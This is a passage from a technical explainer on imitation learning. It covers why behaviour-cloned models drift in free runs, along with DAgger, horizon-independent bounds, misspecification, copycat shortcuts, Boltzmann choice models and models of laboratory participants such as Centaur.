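Recoverability describes what the person could do after a mistake, and it helps a model only if the model has learned to do the same. In Janson's example, if a person who somehow landed in the bad state would step straight back to the good one, they would lose only one point for a wrong turn. Then u would be 1, and the errors would be as recoverable as possible. The cloned model would still lose all 99 points, because no recording shows the way back. Its error rate is 1% in the replay test and 100% in the free run.

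### Training on the model's own mistakes

One way to get a low ε′, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, is to train a separate model for each step. The first model learns from the person's opening move. That model then makes the opening move, the person takes over, and a second model learns from the person's next move. Each later model learns from situations that the earlier models produced, including those caused by their mistakes. The method needs as many models as there are steps, so it is impractical for long tasks such as driving.

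Ross and colleagues get the same benefit with a single model. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Record a person doing the task, and train a first model on the recordings.
2. Let the model do the task on its own, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would do in each of those situations. The answers go into the data but don't affect the run.
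4. Add the new situations and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new model on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary, and keep the model that does best on fresh runs.

If the first kart model drifts towards the edge of the track, the second round of data contains images from near the edge, paired with the person's steering corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images supplied the same kind of data, but here the model's own driving determines which situations need corrections, and the corrections come from a person instead of a formula.

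It isn't obvious that this process settles down. Each new model gets into somewhat different situations, so the training data always lag one round behind. Ross and colleagues deal with this using a result from online learning, the study of programs that must keep making predictions while new data arrive. Suppose there are N rounds. Write πᵢ for the model that runs in round i, and ℓᵢ(π) for the error of any model π in the situations that πᵢ reached. A learner has "no regret" if

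average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ lowest average of ℓᵢ(π) for any single model π + γ

where both averages run over all N rounds and γ shrinks towards zero as N grows. The left side is the average error of the models in their own situations. The first term on the right is the error of the best single model that anyone could have picked afterwards, with all the data available.

Choosing the model that fits all the data so far has this property under fairly standard conditions. Roughly, each new round changes the accumulated data less than the last, so the model also changes less from round to round, and a model that fits the earlier rounds well also fits the next one well. If the average on the left is small, at least one of the N models must have an error no larger than that average in the situations it reached itself. For that model, ε′ is low and the uTε′ bound applies.

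The full guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the models satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error of the best single model on all the data. This version assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of uT.

In the kart game, far fewer rounds were enough. A lap took about 1,000 steering decisions, but after five rounds of one lap each the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. A kart trained by cloning on the same amount of data still fell several times per lap. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger also did much better than cloning, but Mario still travelled only about 3,000 units on average through levels about 4,250 units long. Results improved slightly when the planner took over some of the steps in early rounds,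 probably because the first models otherwise spent so long stuck in one place that they filled the data with near-identical situations.

Even with this guarantee, DAgger can fail in two ways. First, ε_N may be large. A single model must handle both the situations the person reaches and those it reaches itself, and a model that is too simple may fit neither well. As Bagnell puts it, either the learning problem is too hard or one of the models imitates the person well over the whole task. Second, u may be large. The person's answers can teach a model to avoid an irreversible purchase but not to reverse one, so even a rare error of that kind can ruin the rest of the path.

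DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can say, in every round, what they would do in the situations the model reached. Today the demonstrator is often a program. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses DAgger to train simulated walking bodies that act on camera images. The demonstrator is another trained program with direct access to the simulator's internal state, and it can supply actions for any position, as many times as needed. Ordinary people can't easily say what they would have done in thousands of situations they never faced.

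Zhang and colleagues show that, for some continuous movement tasks, adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions during recording makes the repeated questions unnecessary. The recordings then contain small deviations and the demonstrator's corrections, so nobody has to run the model first. Their proof assumes that the effect of a small disturbance fades while the demonstrator is in control, a condition much like recoverability.

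## Does the error always grow with the length of the task?

The T²ε bound covers the worst case for a given error rate in a replay test, in which errors fall where they do the most damage. It doesn't prove that a cloned model must do badly on long tasks, because it doesn't specify what kind of errors training actually produces.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the number of recorded paths a model needs to perform well in free runs doesn't depend on the horizon. Other researchers have since proved that, under different conditions, error can grow in proportion to the horizon, or even exponentially.

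### Why longer recordings can make up for longer tasks

The idea is easiest to see for a person who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a modeller starts with M candidate models, one of which matches the person exactly, and crosses out every candidate that disagrees with the person anywhere in n recorded paths. A bad candidate that would disagree somewhere on a share q of all paths survives one recording with probability 1 − q, and all n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most M × e^(−qn). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for q, we get

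q = ln(M/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, no surviving candidate disagrees with the person on more than this share of paths. With a million candidates, 2,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the share is 0.84%, whether the paths have 10 steps or 1,000.

A longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong when it runs on its own, but it also gives each recording more steps that can reveal a bad candidate, and the two effects cancel. The older analysis misses this because it uses the recordings only to bound the average error per step, then multiplies by the task length T to allow for an error anywhere on the path.

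Janson's model scores 99% in a replay test but always takes a wrong turn at the first step. Because its first step differs from the person's in every recording, the modeller would reject it immediately unless there was no better candidate or training stopped too early.

The theorem that Foster and colleagues prove is more general. It has three assumptions:

- The set of candidates contains the person's true policy.
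- The total cost of a path is always between 0 and some number R.
- The number of candidates is limited and doesn't grow with the horizon. (For models with continuous parameters, a measure of complexity replaces ln M. For simple models it is roughly the number of parameters.)

If the person doesn't act at random and the modeller trains with log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 8R × ln(2M/δ)/n

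As before, J is the expected total cost, π* is the person's policy and π̂ is the model's. (Foster and colleagues write this in terms of rewards, but it works the same way for costs.)

T doesn't appear in the formula, but R can depend on it. If all that matters is whether the simulated customer buys the right kettle, R is 1, and 1,400 recordings are enough to keep the extra cost below 0.1 with a million candidates and δ = 0.05. If every step can cost 1, R equals T, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

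M can also grow with T. If a model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of candidates, M, is the same however long the task is. But if the modeller trains a separate model for each of 100 steps, with 1,000 candidates per step, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations, and ln M is 100 times as large as for a single shared model.

### The proof, and what changes when people act at random

Just as the divergences of single steps add up to the divergence between whole paths, their log losses add up to the log loss of the whole path. Training with log loss therefore picks the candidate that makes the recorded paths most probable as wholes. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. They can show how quickly it converges in squared Hellinger distance, which is

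D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(path) − √Q(path))²

where the sum runs over all possible paths. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no path in common. After n recordings, the distance between the person's paths and the model's free runs is at most 2 ln(2M/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To state this in terms of costs, let ρ be the probability that the model's choice differs from the person's at least once on a path.

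- ρ is the same whether the person or the model is acting, because they pass through the same situations until they first choose differently.
- If the person doesn't act at random, ρ is at most 4D².
- If the two never choose differently, they pay the same costs. Otherwise, the model pays at most R more. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Rρ, which is at most 4R × D².

Because ρ is symmetric, a guarantee about whole paths that the person took is also a guarantee about the model's own paths, so the proof does not have to account for distribution shift.

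For people who do act at random, ρ is useless, since even a perfect model often chooses differently from the person. Foster and colleagues prove a separate bound whose main term is proportional to √(σ² ln(M/δ)/n), where σ² is at most the variance in total cost across the person's paths. If only the outcome matters, the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon. But the error now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

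If every step can cost 1, the number of recordings needed to keep the total error fixed can grow with T², where T is the number of steps. Suppose half of all shoppers take a route on which every later step costs 1, and the rest take a route that costs nothing. With n recordings, the modeller's estimate of the share taking the costly route is typically off by about 0.5/√n, and the error in the total cost is T times as large. Keeping that error within 1 takes about 2,500 recordings for 100 steps and 10,000 for 200. The error as a share of the maximum cost doesn't grow with T. If no single action can change the remaining cost by much, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to T.

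Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the person during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on these guarantees in general, even if every error is easy to recover from. It can still help with particular problems. In one example, the person's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second can easily make up for a wrong first one. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

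The results above concern copying people as they are, including their slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the modeller has recordings with random slips but wants the policy without them. If each action has a 5% chance of being a slip, the number of recordings that cloning needs in the worst case grows roughly as 1/0.95ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. That is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200. Only about one in 170 recordings of 100 steps contains no slip. This problem might affect a chess model of the moves people meant to play, but it doesn't affect one that predicts the moves they actually play.

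### Experiments with programs as demonstrators

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network that could already do the task. They recorded its runs and trained a second network of the same design to copy it. Using the same design ensured that the set of candidates contained the demonstrator. They also scaled the rewards so that a longer run wasn't worth more.

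In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the copy's shortfall stayed about the same as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the video game BeamRider, the copy did slightly better on longer runs, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data. As the horizon grew, performance fell slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task about closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute both declines to the tasks becoming harder. In the bracket task, the demonstrator's network became more complex as the sequences grew longer, so the third assumption failed.

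The results fit the theory, but the experiments were designed to satisfy its most demanding assumption, that the learner can match the demonstrator exactly. A network can do this when it copies another network of the same design, but nobody knows how to ensure it when the demonstrator is human.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

The proof also needs a model that can make exactly the same choice as the person. This is possible for chess moves or buttons on a page, but not for a steering angle, because 10.01 degrees counts as a different choice from 10 degrees even though the difference hardly matters. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get very close to a smooth function from examples and still almost never match it exactly.

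They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in conditions that look easy. In these tasks, the demonstrator's actions change smoothly with the situation and are never random, and the effect of any disturbance fades quickly, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. For some of them, when any smooth copy without memory acts on its own for T steps, its worst-case error is at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own paths, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

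The proof involves two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't copy the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrator well destabilises one of the worlds, where each small error leads to a larger one. If the learner knew how the world responds to its actions, it could avoid the dangerous policies.

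The result doesn't cover policies that have memory, change abruptly, or act more randomly in some situations than in others. In simulations of the hard case, committing to four or eight actions at a time greatly reduced the growth of errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a formula for a related worst case, in which the error grows as 2ᵀ over T steps. Committing to k actions at a time reduces the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, committing to five actions at a time reduces the growth factor from about a million to about 1,300.

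Wider data help too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations cover a broad enough range of situations, which supports Zhang and colleagues' approach of disturbing the demonstrator on purpose. But if the system is unstable when nobody controls it, the error on some tasks grows exponentially for every method that learns only from recordings.

These are worst cases, and real tasks can be much kinder. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet its copies got no worse over 500 steps.

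### When none of the candidates matches the person

The assumption that the candidates include the person's true policy matters even more. Without it, training with log loss can choose a model whose free runs get worse as the task gets longer, even if a much better candidate was available.

Suppose again that people pick the left of two slot machines 60% of the time in every round, and that the modeller must choose between two models. Model A gives the left machine the correct probability of 60% for 99% of people, but only 5% for the other 1%, who are identifiable at the start. Model B gives the left machine 53% for everybody.

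Model A has an average divergence of 0.0114 nats per round, all of it from the 1% of people it gets badly wrong, while Model B's average is 0.0099. Model B therefore has the lower log loss, and with enough data, training will select it. The table compares the two models by total variation distance, the largest error in the predicted probability of any event.

| Rounds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
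| 10 | at most 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 100 | at most 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.01 | 0.97 |

Log loss adds up over the steps, so a model that is very wrong about a few people is penalized for them again in every round. But a path in a free run can't be more than completely wrong, so those few people count only once in the error over whole paths. Model B's small error affects everyone and accumulates. More recordings would only make it more certain that training selects Model B.

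*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in general. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the truth, training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is about T times as large, up to the maximum possible. The problem is even worse when a candidate gives zero probability to an action that a person takes even once, because its log loss becomes infinite and training rejects it, however good it is otherwise.

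Changing the loss function has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step can have an error larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. In their example for this broader claim, the best candidate's error is only about 2⁻ᵀ, so the result may not matter much in practice. Comparing candidates on whole paths avoids the problem in principle, but it takes far too much computation for most models. If a standard assumption from cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can completely remove the dependence on T, even for a fairly simple class of models.

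Some experimental evidence suggests that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data. Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps for their simulated walking bodies. The copy saw only the last three camera images, so it had less information than the demonstrator and couldn't always match its actions. Even after they scaled the rewards to remove the effect of length, the shortfall from cloning grew strongly with the horizon, while the shortfall from DAgger grew less. Since Foster and colleagues found little growth in similar tasks with a copy that could match its demonstrator, Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification is the more fundamental cause. The comparison is indirect, because the two experiments also used different demonstrators and inputs.

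Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested one kind of misspecification more directly. They trained models on simulated robot tasks, such as assembling furniture, to copy demonstrator programs that either had memory or did not. The models saw only the two most recent images. When the demonstrator had memory, the models did better if they carried out several actions before taking in new images. When it had none, taking in new images after every action usually worked best. In the furniture task, adding DAgger-style corrections made much less difference than changing whether the demonstrator had memory. Once the models saw enough of the history, carrying out several actions at a time no longer helped. The study measured success rates rather than how error grows with task length, but its results suggest that a failure that looks like compounding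 error can come from a model with too little memory.

### Rock-paper-scissors with known rules

Researchers can't easily check whether a model of people has found the right rule, because nobody knows that rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, therefore use programs with known rules as the players in rock-paper-scissors. Some choose at random with fixed probabilities, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Others react to the opponent, for example by copying its last move.

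In the main simulation test, a language model read 1,000 rounds between a random player and a reactive one. It then had to name both strategies and generate the next 1,000 rounds, which Wang and colleagues scored in blocks of 100. They also ran a replay test, with these results:

| Replay accuracy | DeepSeek Reasoner | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all cases | 93.3% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 52.5% |
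| When the model named the player correctly | 97.2% | 89.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

In the free runs, Wang and colleagues compared each move with the one the true rule required, given the model's own earlier moves. An early mistake could therefore change which later move was correct, but it didn't automatically make later moves wrong. The stronger models followed the rules slightly less well over the early rounds and then levelled off, while the weaker models' performance stayed mostly the same throughout.

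Errors clustered in certain runs. If a model broke the rule in 6.7% of rounds independently, it would get through 100 rounds without a mistake only about 0.1% of the time. But in some cases, the share of runs without any mistakes was at least as high as the share in which the model named the player correctly. The model seems to have mostly either inferred the rule at the start and kept to it, or never inferred it.

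A wrong rule can be hard to spot from overall statistics. Of 282 strategies that the models identified wrongly, 41.8% still produced frequencies of rock, paper and scissors within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the true ones. For example, if an opponent plays all three moves equally often, a player who copies the opponent will too, and so will a player who chooses at random, so the two can be told apart only by the order of their moves.

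Rules that depended on the last two rounds were harder. DeepSeek Reasoner still usually recognised the player, but it produced fewer error-free blocks of 100 rounds. In a separate test with random sequences made up of three letters, most models did much worse when each letter depended on the previous eight, and telling them the rule didn't reliably help. A simple program that counted patterns in the same sequence was more stable.

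These results are only partly relevant to models of human behavior. The players were programs with simple rules, and the language models inferred those rules from a prompt instead of training on recordings, so the theorems above don't apply directly. But the results show that free runs can be wrong from the start without getting steadily worse.

### Which conditions do human models meet?

Models of human behavior usually meet most of the conditions for horizon-independence. A shopping model typically uses the same parameters at every step, and its user can choose a score with a fixed maximum, such as whether the session ends in a purchase. Clicks and chess moves are chosen from a list of options, so exponential growth is mainly a concern for models of driving, walking and other continuous movements. Randomness in people's choices means the model needs more data, but the amount still doesn't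 depend on the horizon if only the outcome matters.

The assumption most likely to fail is that one of the candidates matches the person. It can hold even when people have hidden plans. As Rohatgi and colleagues point out, we can write any distribution over sequences as a series of next-step probabilities, each of which depends on everything so far. A flexible enough model that uses the whole session history could therefore reproduce the paths of a population of shoppers without any direct information about their plans. But many models use only the current situation or a short history, and even a long history may not help if the person reacts to something the recording leaves out. For example, a driver may slow down because a pedestrian glances at the road. If the camera misses the glance, the model can't link the driver's braking to the pedestrian's next step.

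The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the task gets longer. Suppose that even the best available model has a divergence of 0.001 nats per step, about the same as predicting 57.8% when the true probability is 60%. Over an average shopping session of nine actions, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the model's probability for any event to at most 0.07. Over a joined-up path of 86 actions, the limit rises to 0.21. This error doesn't come from a lack of data, so more recordings can't remove it.

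## What does a model miss when it treats each choice separately?

A model can produce paths that nobody takes even if every situation is familiar and its probabilities are right in each one. Suppose a route passes ten junctions, and both turnings at each junction lead to the next one. Half of the population always turns left, and the other half always turns right. A model that sees only the current junction can do no better than give each turn a probability of 50%, which matches the share of people who take it. When the model generates a whole route, it picks left or right at random ten times, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths are equally likely. People take only two of these paths. The other 1,022, which mix left and right turns, make up about 99.8% of the model's runs.

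This isn't distribution shift, because the recordings include every junction. More recordings would give the same 50%. DAgger wouldn't help either, because if we asked people what they would do at the junctions the model reached, half would answer "left" and half "right".

The model's per-step accuracy is only 50% here, so a replay test would at least suggest that something is missing. But the same failure can occur at high accuracy. If 95% of people always turn right and 5% always turn left, a model without memory predicts 95% of turns correctly. Yet about 40% of its free runs mix left and right turns, which no person does, and almost none turn left every time, although 5% of people do.

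Adding memory of the previous turn solves the problem in this example. The model's predictions are then uncertain only at the first junction, and its free runs reproduce both groups in the right proportions.

People carry many things from one step to the next besides habits. A shopper may have a budget of €30, a plan to compare three kettles before buying, or a belief that glass kettles break easily. If a model sees only the current page, it has to average over shoppers with different budgets. When it generates a whole sequence of choices, it may reject a €40 kettle, as a shopper with little money would, and then buy one for €60. The model is misspecified because it lacks information that is in the shopper's head. Chess models that average over many players have a similar problem.

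### Repeating the last choice

If the model is shown the person's earlier choices to solve this problem, it can simply repeat the last one. In the slot-machine task, where the person switches once in 100 rounds, a model that does this is almost always right in a replay test but never switches in a free run.

Letting the rule switch at random doesn't help much. If it repeats the last choice with probability 98/99, the value that best fits the record, it switches once per run on average, like the person. But its switches are random and unrelated to which machine is paying out, so 37% of runs never switch, 26% switch more than once, and only about 4% switch exactly once and do so within ten rounds after the machines swap.

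In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) use a similar task to argue that psychologists should judge models by the behaviour they generate. The task had 30 rounds and two machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after round 15. The participant was a program that slowly learned each machine's value, with some random noise. The researchers fitted two simple rules to its choices. One repeated the last choice with a certain probability. The other, "win-stay, lose-switch", tended to repeat a choice that had paid out and to change after one that hadn't.

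The repetition rule predicted the choices better, although it ignores payouts. This is probably because even the better machine fails to pay one time in five, and a slow learner usually stays with it anyway. But when Palminteri and colleagues had the repetition rule generate its own choices, those choices didn't adjust to the swap at all.

They conclude that researchers should reject any model that can't reproduce the effect under study, however well it predicts single choices. In their survey of about 300 studies, up to 82% of those that used computational models reported no simulations. They recommend simulating the candidate models before the experiment, to check that the models behave differently on the task, and again afterwards with the fitted parameters.

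But simulation only tests the effects that someone thinks to look for. In another comparison in the same paper, a standard learning model reproduced the swap, but a rule based on the history of choices predicted better. Noise in the participant's learning had made successive choices depend on each other, and the standard model did not capture this dependence. The better prediction score was therefore evidence of a real pattern, though not the one the task was about.

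### The same shortcut in neural networks

Neural networks can learn this shortcut without anyone building it in. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving model whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is almost always on during braking, so the model can predict well by braking when the light is on. In a free run, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light doesn't start braking.

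They created a similar situation in the video game Pong by drawing a number on the screen that showed the player's last action. The model that saw the number predicted new recordings better than one that didn't, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers trained two driving models in a realistic video game. The models were identical except that one also saw where the car had recently been. This model did better on recorded data, but it drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. (The number of collisions varied a lot between runs.)

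In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a model's tendency to repeat the previous action the "copycat problem". They expect it when successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can infer the previous action from its input. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green. A model that copies the driver's previous action is right at every step except the one where the driver sets off. When the model drives on its own, it copies its own braking and never sets off.

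To test for copying of past actions, Wen and colleagues cloned programs that controlled six simulated robots. They then trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the clones were easier to predict than the originals. For Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the prediction error was about one-fifth as large for the clones. With another robot, some clones never started moving.

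They also trained clones whose internal representation contained as little information as possible about the previous action, except what was useful for predicting the next one. For a hopping robot, this made the error on recorded actions about ten times larger but more than doubled the reward in free runs. The reward measures how well the robot hops, not how closely it resembles the demonstrator, but the result shows that much of a clone's accuracy on recorded actions can come from copying the previous action.

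Deleting past actions from the input isn't enough because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out, models commonly learn to recover them from past images. For example, two successive images of a road show whether the car is moving, which suggests whether the driver was braking.

Copying is closely related to distribution shift, but it can happen even when the individual images look familiar, as a green light does no matter who is driving.

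### When a model's own actions mislead it

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that a model can get stuck repeating itself even with exact information about how the demonstrator behaves. In their example, one of five buttons is correct, and the correct button changes from run to run. The demonstrator knows the correct button and usually presses it. The model doesn't have this information, but after each press it gets a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes mistaken.

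Let c be the correct button, aᵢ the button pressed at step i, and fᵢ the signal that follows. When the model watches a demonstrator, it can estimate c with Bayes' rule:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × Πᵢ [π*(aᵢ | c) × p(fᵢ | aᵢ, c)]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", Π multiplies the terms for all past steps, and π*(aᵢ | c) is the probability that the demonstrator presses aᵢ when c is correct. The formula includes this last term because the demonstrator's presses are evidence of what the demonstrator knows. But in a free run, the model makes the presses itself, so they give no evidence about c. A cloned model includes the term anyway, because every past action in its training data came from the demonstrator.

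Suppose the demonstrator presses the correct button 95% of the time, and the signal is mistaken 20% of the time. The cloned model presses a button at random, and the signal reads "wrong". The probability that this button is correct should fall from 20% to 6%. The model's estimate instead rises to 83%, because it treats the press as the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator rarely presses a wrong button. If the model presses the same button again and the signal again reads "wrong", its estimate rises to 99%.

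If the signal is mistaken only 1% of the time, the model's estimate after one "wrong" is 16%, and it will probably try another button. A modest change in the task can therefore determine whether the model gets stuck. Swamy and colleagues found such sharp boundaries in simulations of 2,000 presses. In one case where the clone got stuck, it kept pressing its first button, so it did no better than chance. A model without the misleading term matched the demonstrator whenever the signal carried any information.

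### When does history help?

In the junction example, a model should use its own past turns as evidence. If its first turn is left, it is simulating a person who turns left, and it should keep turning left. This is right here because the hidden fact is about the person, and the model can simulate either kind of person. Habits, tastes and budgets are also hidden facts about the person.

In the button example, the hidden fact is about the world, and the model's choices can't change it. Suppose some drivers have heard on the radio that a road is closed and take another. A model without this information may turn towards the closed road. If it then treats its own turn as evidence that the road is open, it will keep going.

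A history can also reveal facts that a single observation leaves out. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a single observation didn't include the speed of the robots' joints, but the models could estimate it from two successive observations. Adding the second observation improved the average reward in five of the six tasks. For one running robot, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the demonstrator. The models still copied past actions, so a history can improve results overall while also encouraging this shortcut.

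In a simplified setting, Song and colleagues prove that a model that sees only a short history can do well if the hidden state changes predictably, but that random changes can leave an error that training can't remove.

Even when the history contains everything the model needs, the shortcut can be easier to learn than the real reason for an action. In the slot-machine task, a model that learned when people switch would get only one more prediction right per session than the repetition rule, and 100 sessions contain only 100 switches to learn from. More information about the person may help. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to make a model rely on what influenced their actions.

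### The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

Another common way to model people starts from what they want instead of from recordings of what they do. The Boltzmann model assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Its formula is

p(path) ∝ exp(β × Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward the person gets from action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the sum runs over all steps. (Some versions give later rewards less weight.) The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, all paths are equally likely, and as β grows, the person almost always takes the best one.

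Suppose someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, which take 12, 10 and 15 minutes. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit and β is 1, the model gives the routes probabilities of 12%, 88% and 1%. Now suppose the person takes route A four days in a row. The model gives this a probability of about 1 in 5,000, but it still predicts an 88% chance of route B on the fifth day.

A model that treats each choice separately assumes that a person's errors at different steps are independent, as Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) explain in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Given the current situation and the person's goal, its prediction doesn't depend on what the person did earlier. If the model generated a whole sequence of choices, it would therefore show someone who takes route B on most days and occasionally takes another route, while the real person takes route A every day.

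*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting β vary between situations, because people are more reliable at some things than others. This might make the model more realistic, but once β is fixed for each situation, past errors still don't affect the prediction. Lerner didn't carry out the planned tests on people.

### Treating errors as consistent

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to assume that people choose a whole policy in this noisy way, rather than a path:

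p(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π, whereas J was the cost in the earlier bounds. This model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, starts with a probability for every policy and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the person acts. After the person makes an error, the model therefore predicts the same error with higher probability.

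In a simplified version of the commuting example, each person takes their usual route 90% of the time and each of the other two routes 5% of the time. Before it has data on a person's choices, the model assigns a probability of 12% to A being their usual route, 87% to B and 1% to C. It therefore predicts route A with a probability of 15% on the first day, 65% after the person has taken it once, and 90% after they have taken it four days in a row.

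Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a list of random numbers as an extra input. Each list produces a different policy. Training rewarded policies for doing well at the task and for differing from each other. They then ran 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict each policy's next action from its earlier ones. The second network uses earlier actions to infer what kind of person is acting, much as a model should in the junction example.

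The Boltzmann policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned model trained on other people's games, without training on any human games itself. It adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. Its predictions improved when a setting made the policies more consistent, which supports the idea that people's errors persist.

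Part of the Boltzmann model's disadvantage comes from the "stay" action, which means doing nothing. Most recorded actions were "stay", so a model can get a good score just by predicting it often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model improved, though the other two models still beat it. The behaviour-cloned model was then slightly more accurate than the policy distribution.

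These were all replay tests, so they show that a player's earlier actions help to predict later ones, but not that free runs would look like human games. The method also requires knowing the person's goal. The goal is easy to identify in Overcooked, where players serve soup, but much harder when someone is browsing a shop.

### Writing a person's routine as a program

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a different approach that doesn't require knowing the person's goal. ROTE assumes that people often follow simple routines, and tries to write the routine as a short computer program. A language model reads a record of someone's actions and writes many Python programs that might explain them. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits the recorded actions. It treats an action that doesn't match the program as an unlikely slip, so a few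 slips don't rule a program out. To predict what the person will do next, ROTE runs the best programs and combines their predictions according to their weights.

A program can keep track of where it is in a plan, so it is well suited to free runs. For the slot machines, the program might be "stay with a machine until it fails to pay three times in a row, then switch". If the machines pay out 80% and 20% of the time, a simulated player with this rule would switch, on average, about five rounds after the two rates are swapped.

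Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten routines in a simple grid world, such as patrolling the edge or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE predicted their actions better than behaviour cloning and two methods based on language models, whether predicting one step ahead or several steps without seeing what the person did in between. On average, it was about as accurate as human observers predicting the same actions. It beat them on some repetitive routines but did worse on patrolling clockwise and moving the pink blocks. In tests with scripted characters, ROTE's programs also worked on a new map, though less accurately.

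The participants had instructions to follow a routine, so their behaviour was probably easier to write as a program than most human behaviour. Even so, they didn't follow the routines rigidly. ROTE predicted their actions best when its programs had defined stages but could otherwise contain any code. A stricter format made its predictions worse.

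## What happens when models of laboratory participants run on their own?

Psychology experiments are convenient for comparing replay tests with free runs. The tasks are short and a computer can simulate the environment, so researchers don't have to rebuild a shopping site to find out what a simulated participant would do next.

The best-known model of laboratory participants is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They first wrote out the sessions of 60,092 participants as text, including the instructions, each choice and any feedback. This collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and category learning. They then used behaviour cloning, training the model to predict each choice from the session up to that point. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and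 trained only an added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 on participants whose data had been held out of training, compared with 0.56 for a set of cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when tasks were changed. Its log loss was 0.42 on a game with three slot machines, although the slot-machine games in its training data had either two machines or more than three. The comparison is a little unfair to the cognitive models, as Namazova and colleagues point out. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone.

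### Centaur's first free runs

Binz and colleagues recognised that a free run is a much stronger test, and they simulated Centaur on three tasks.

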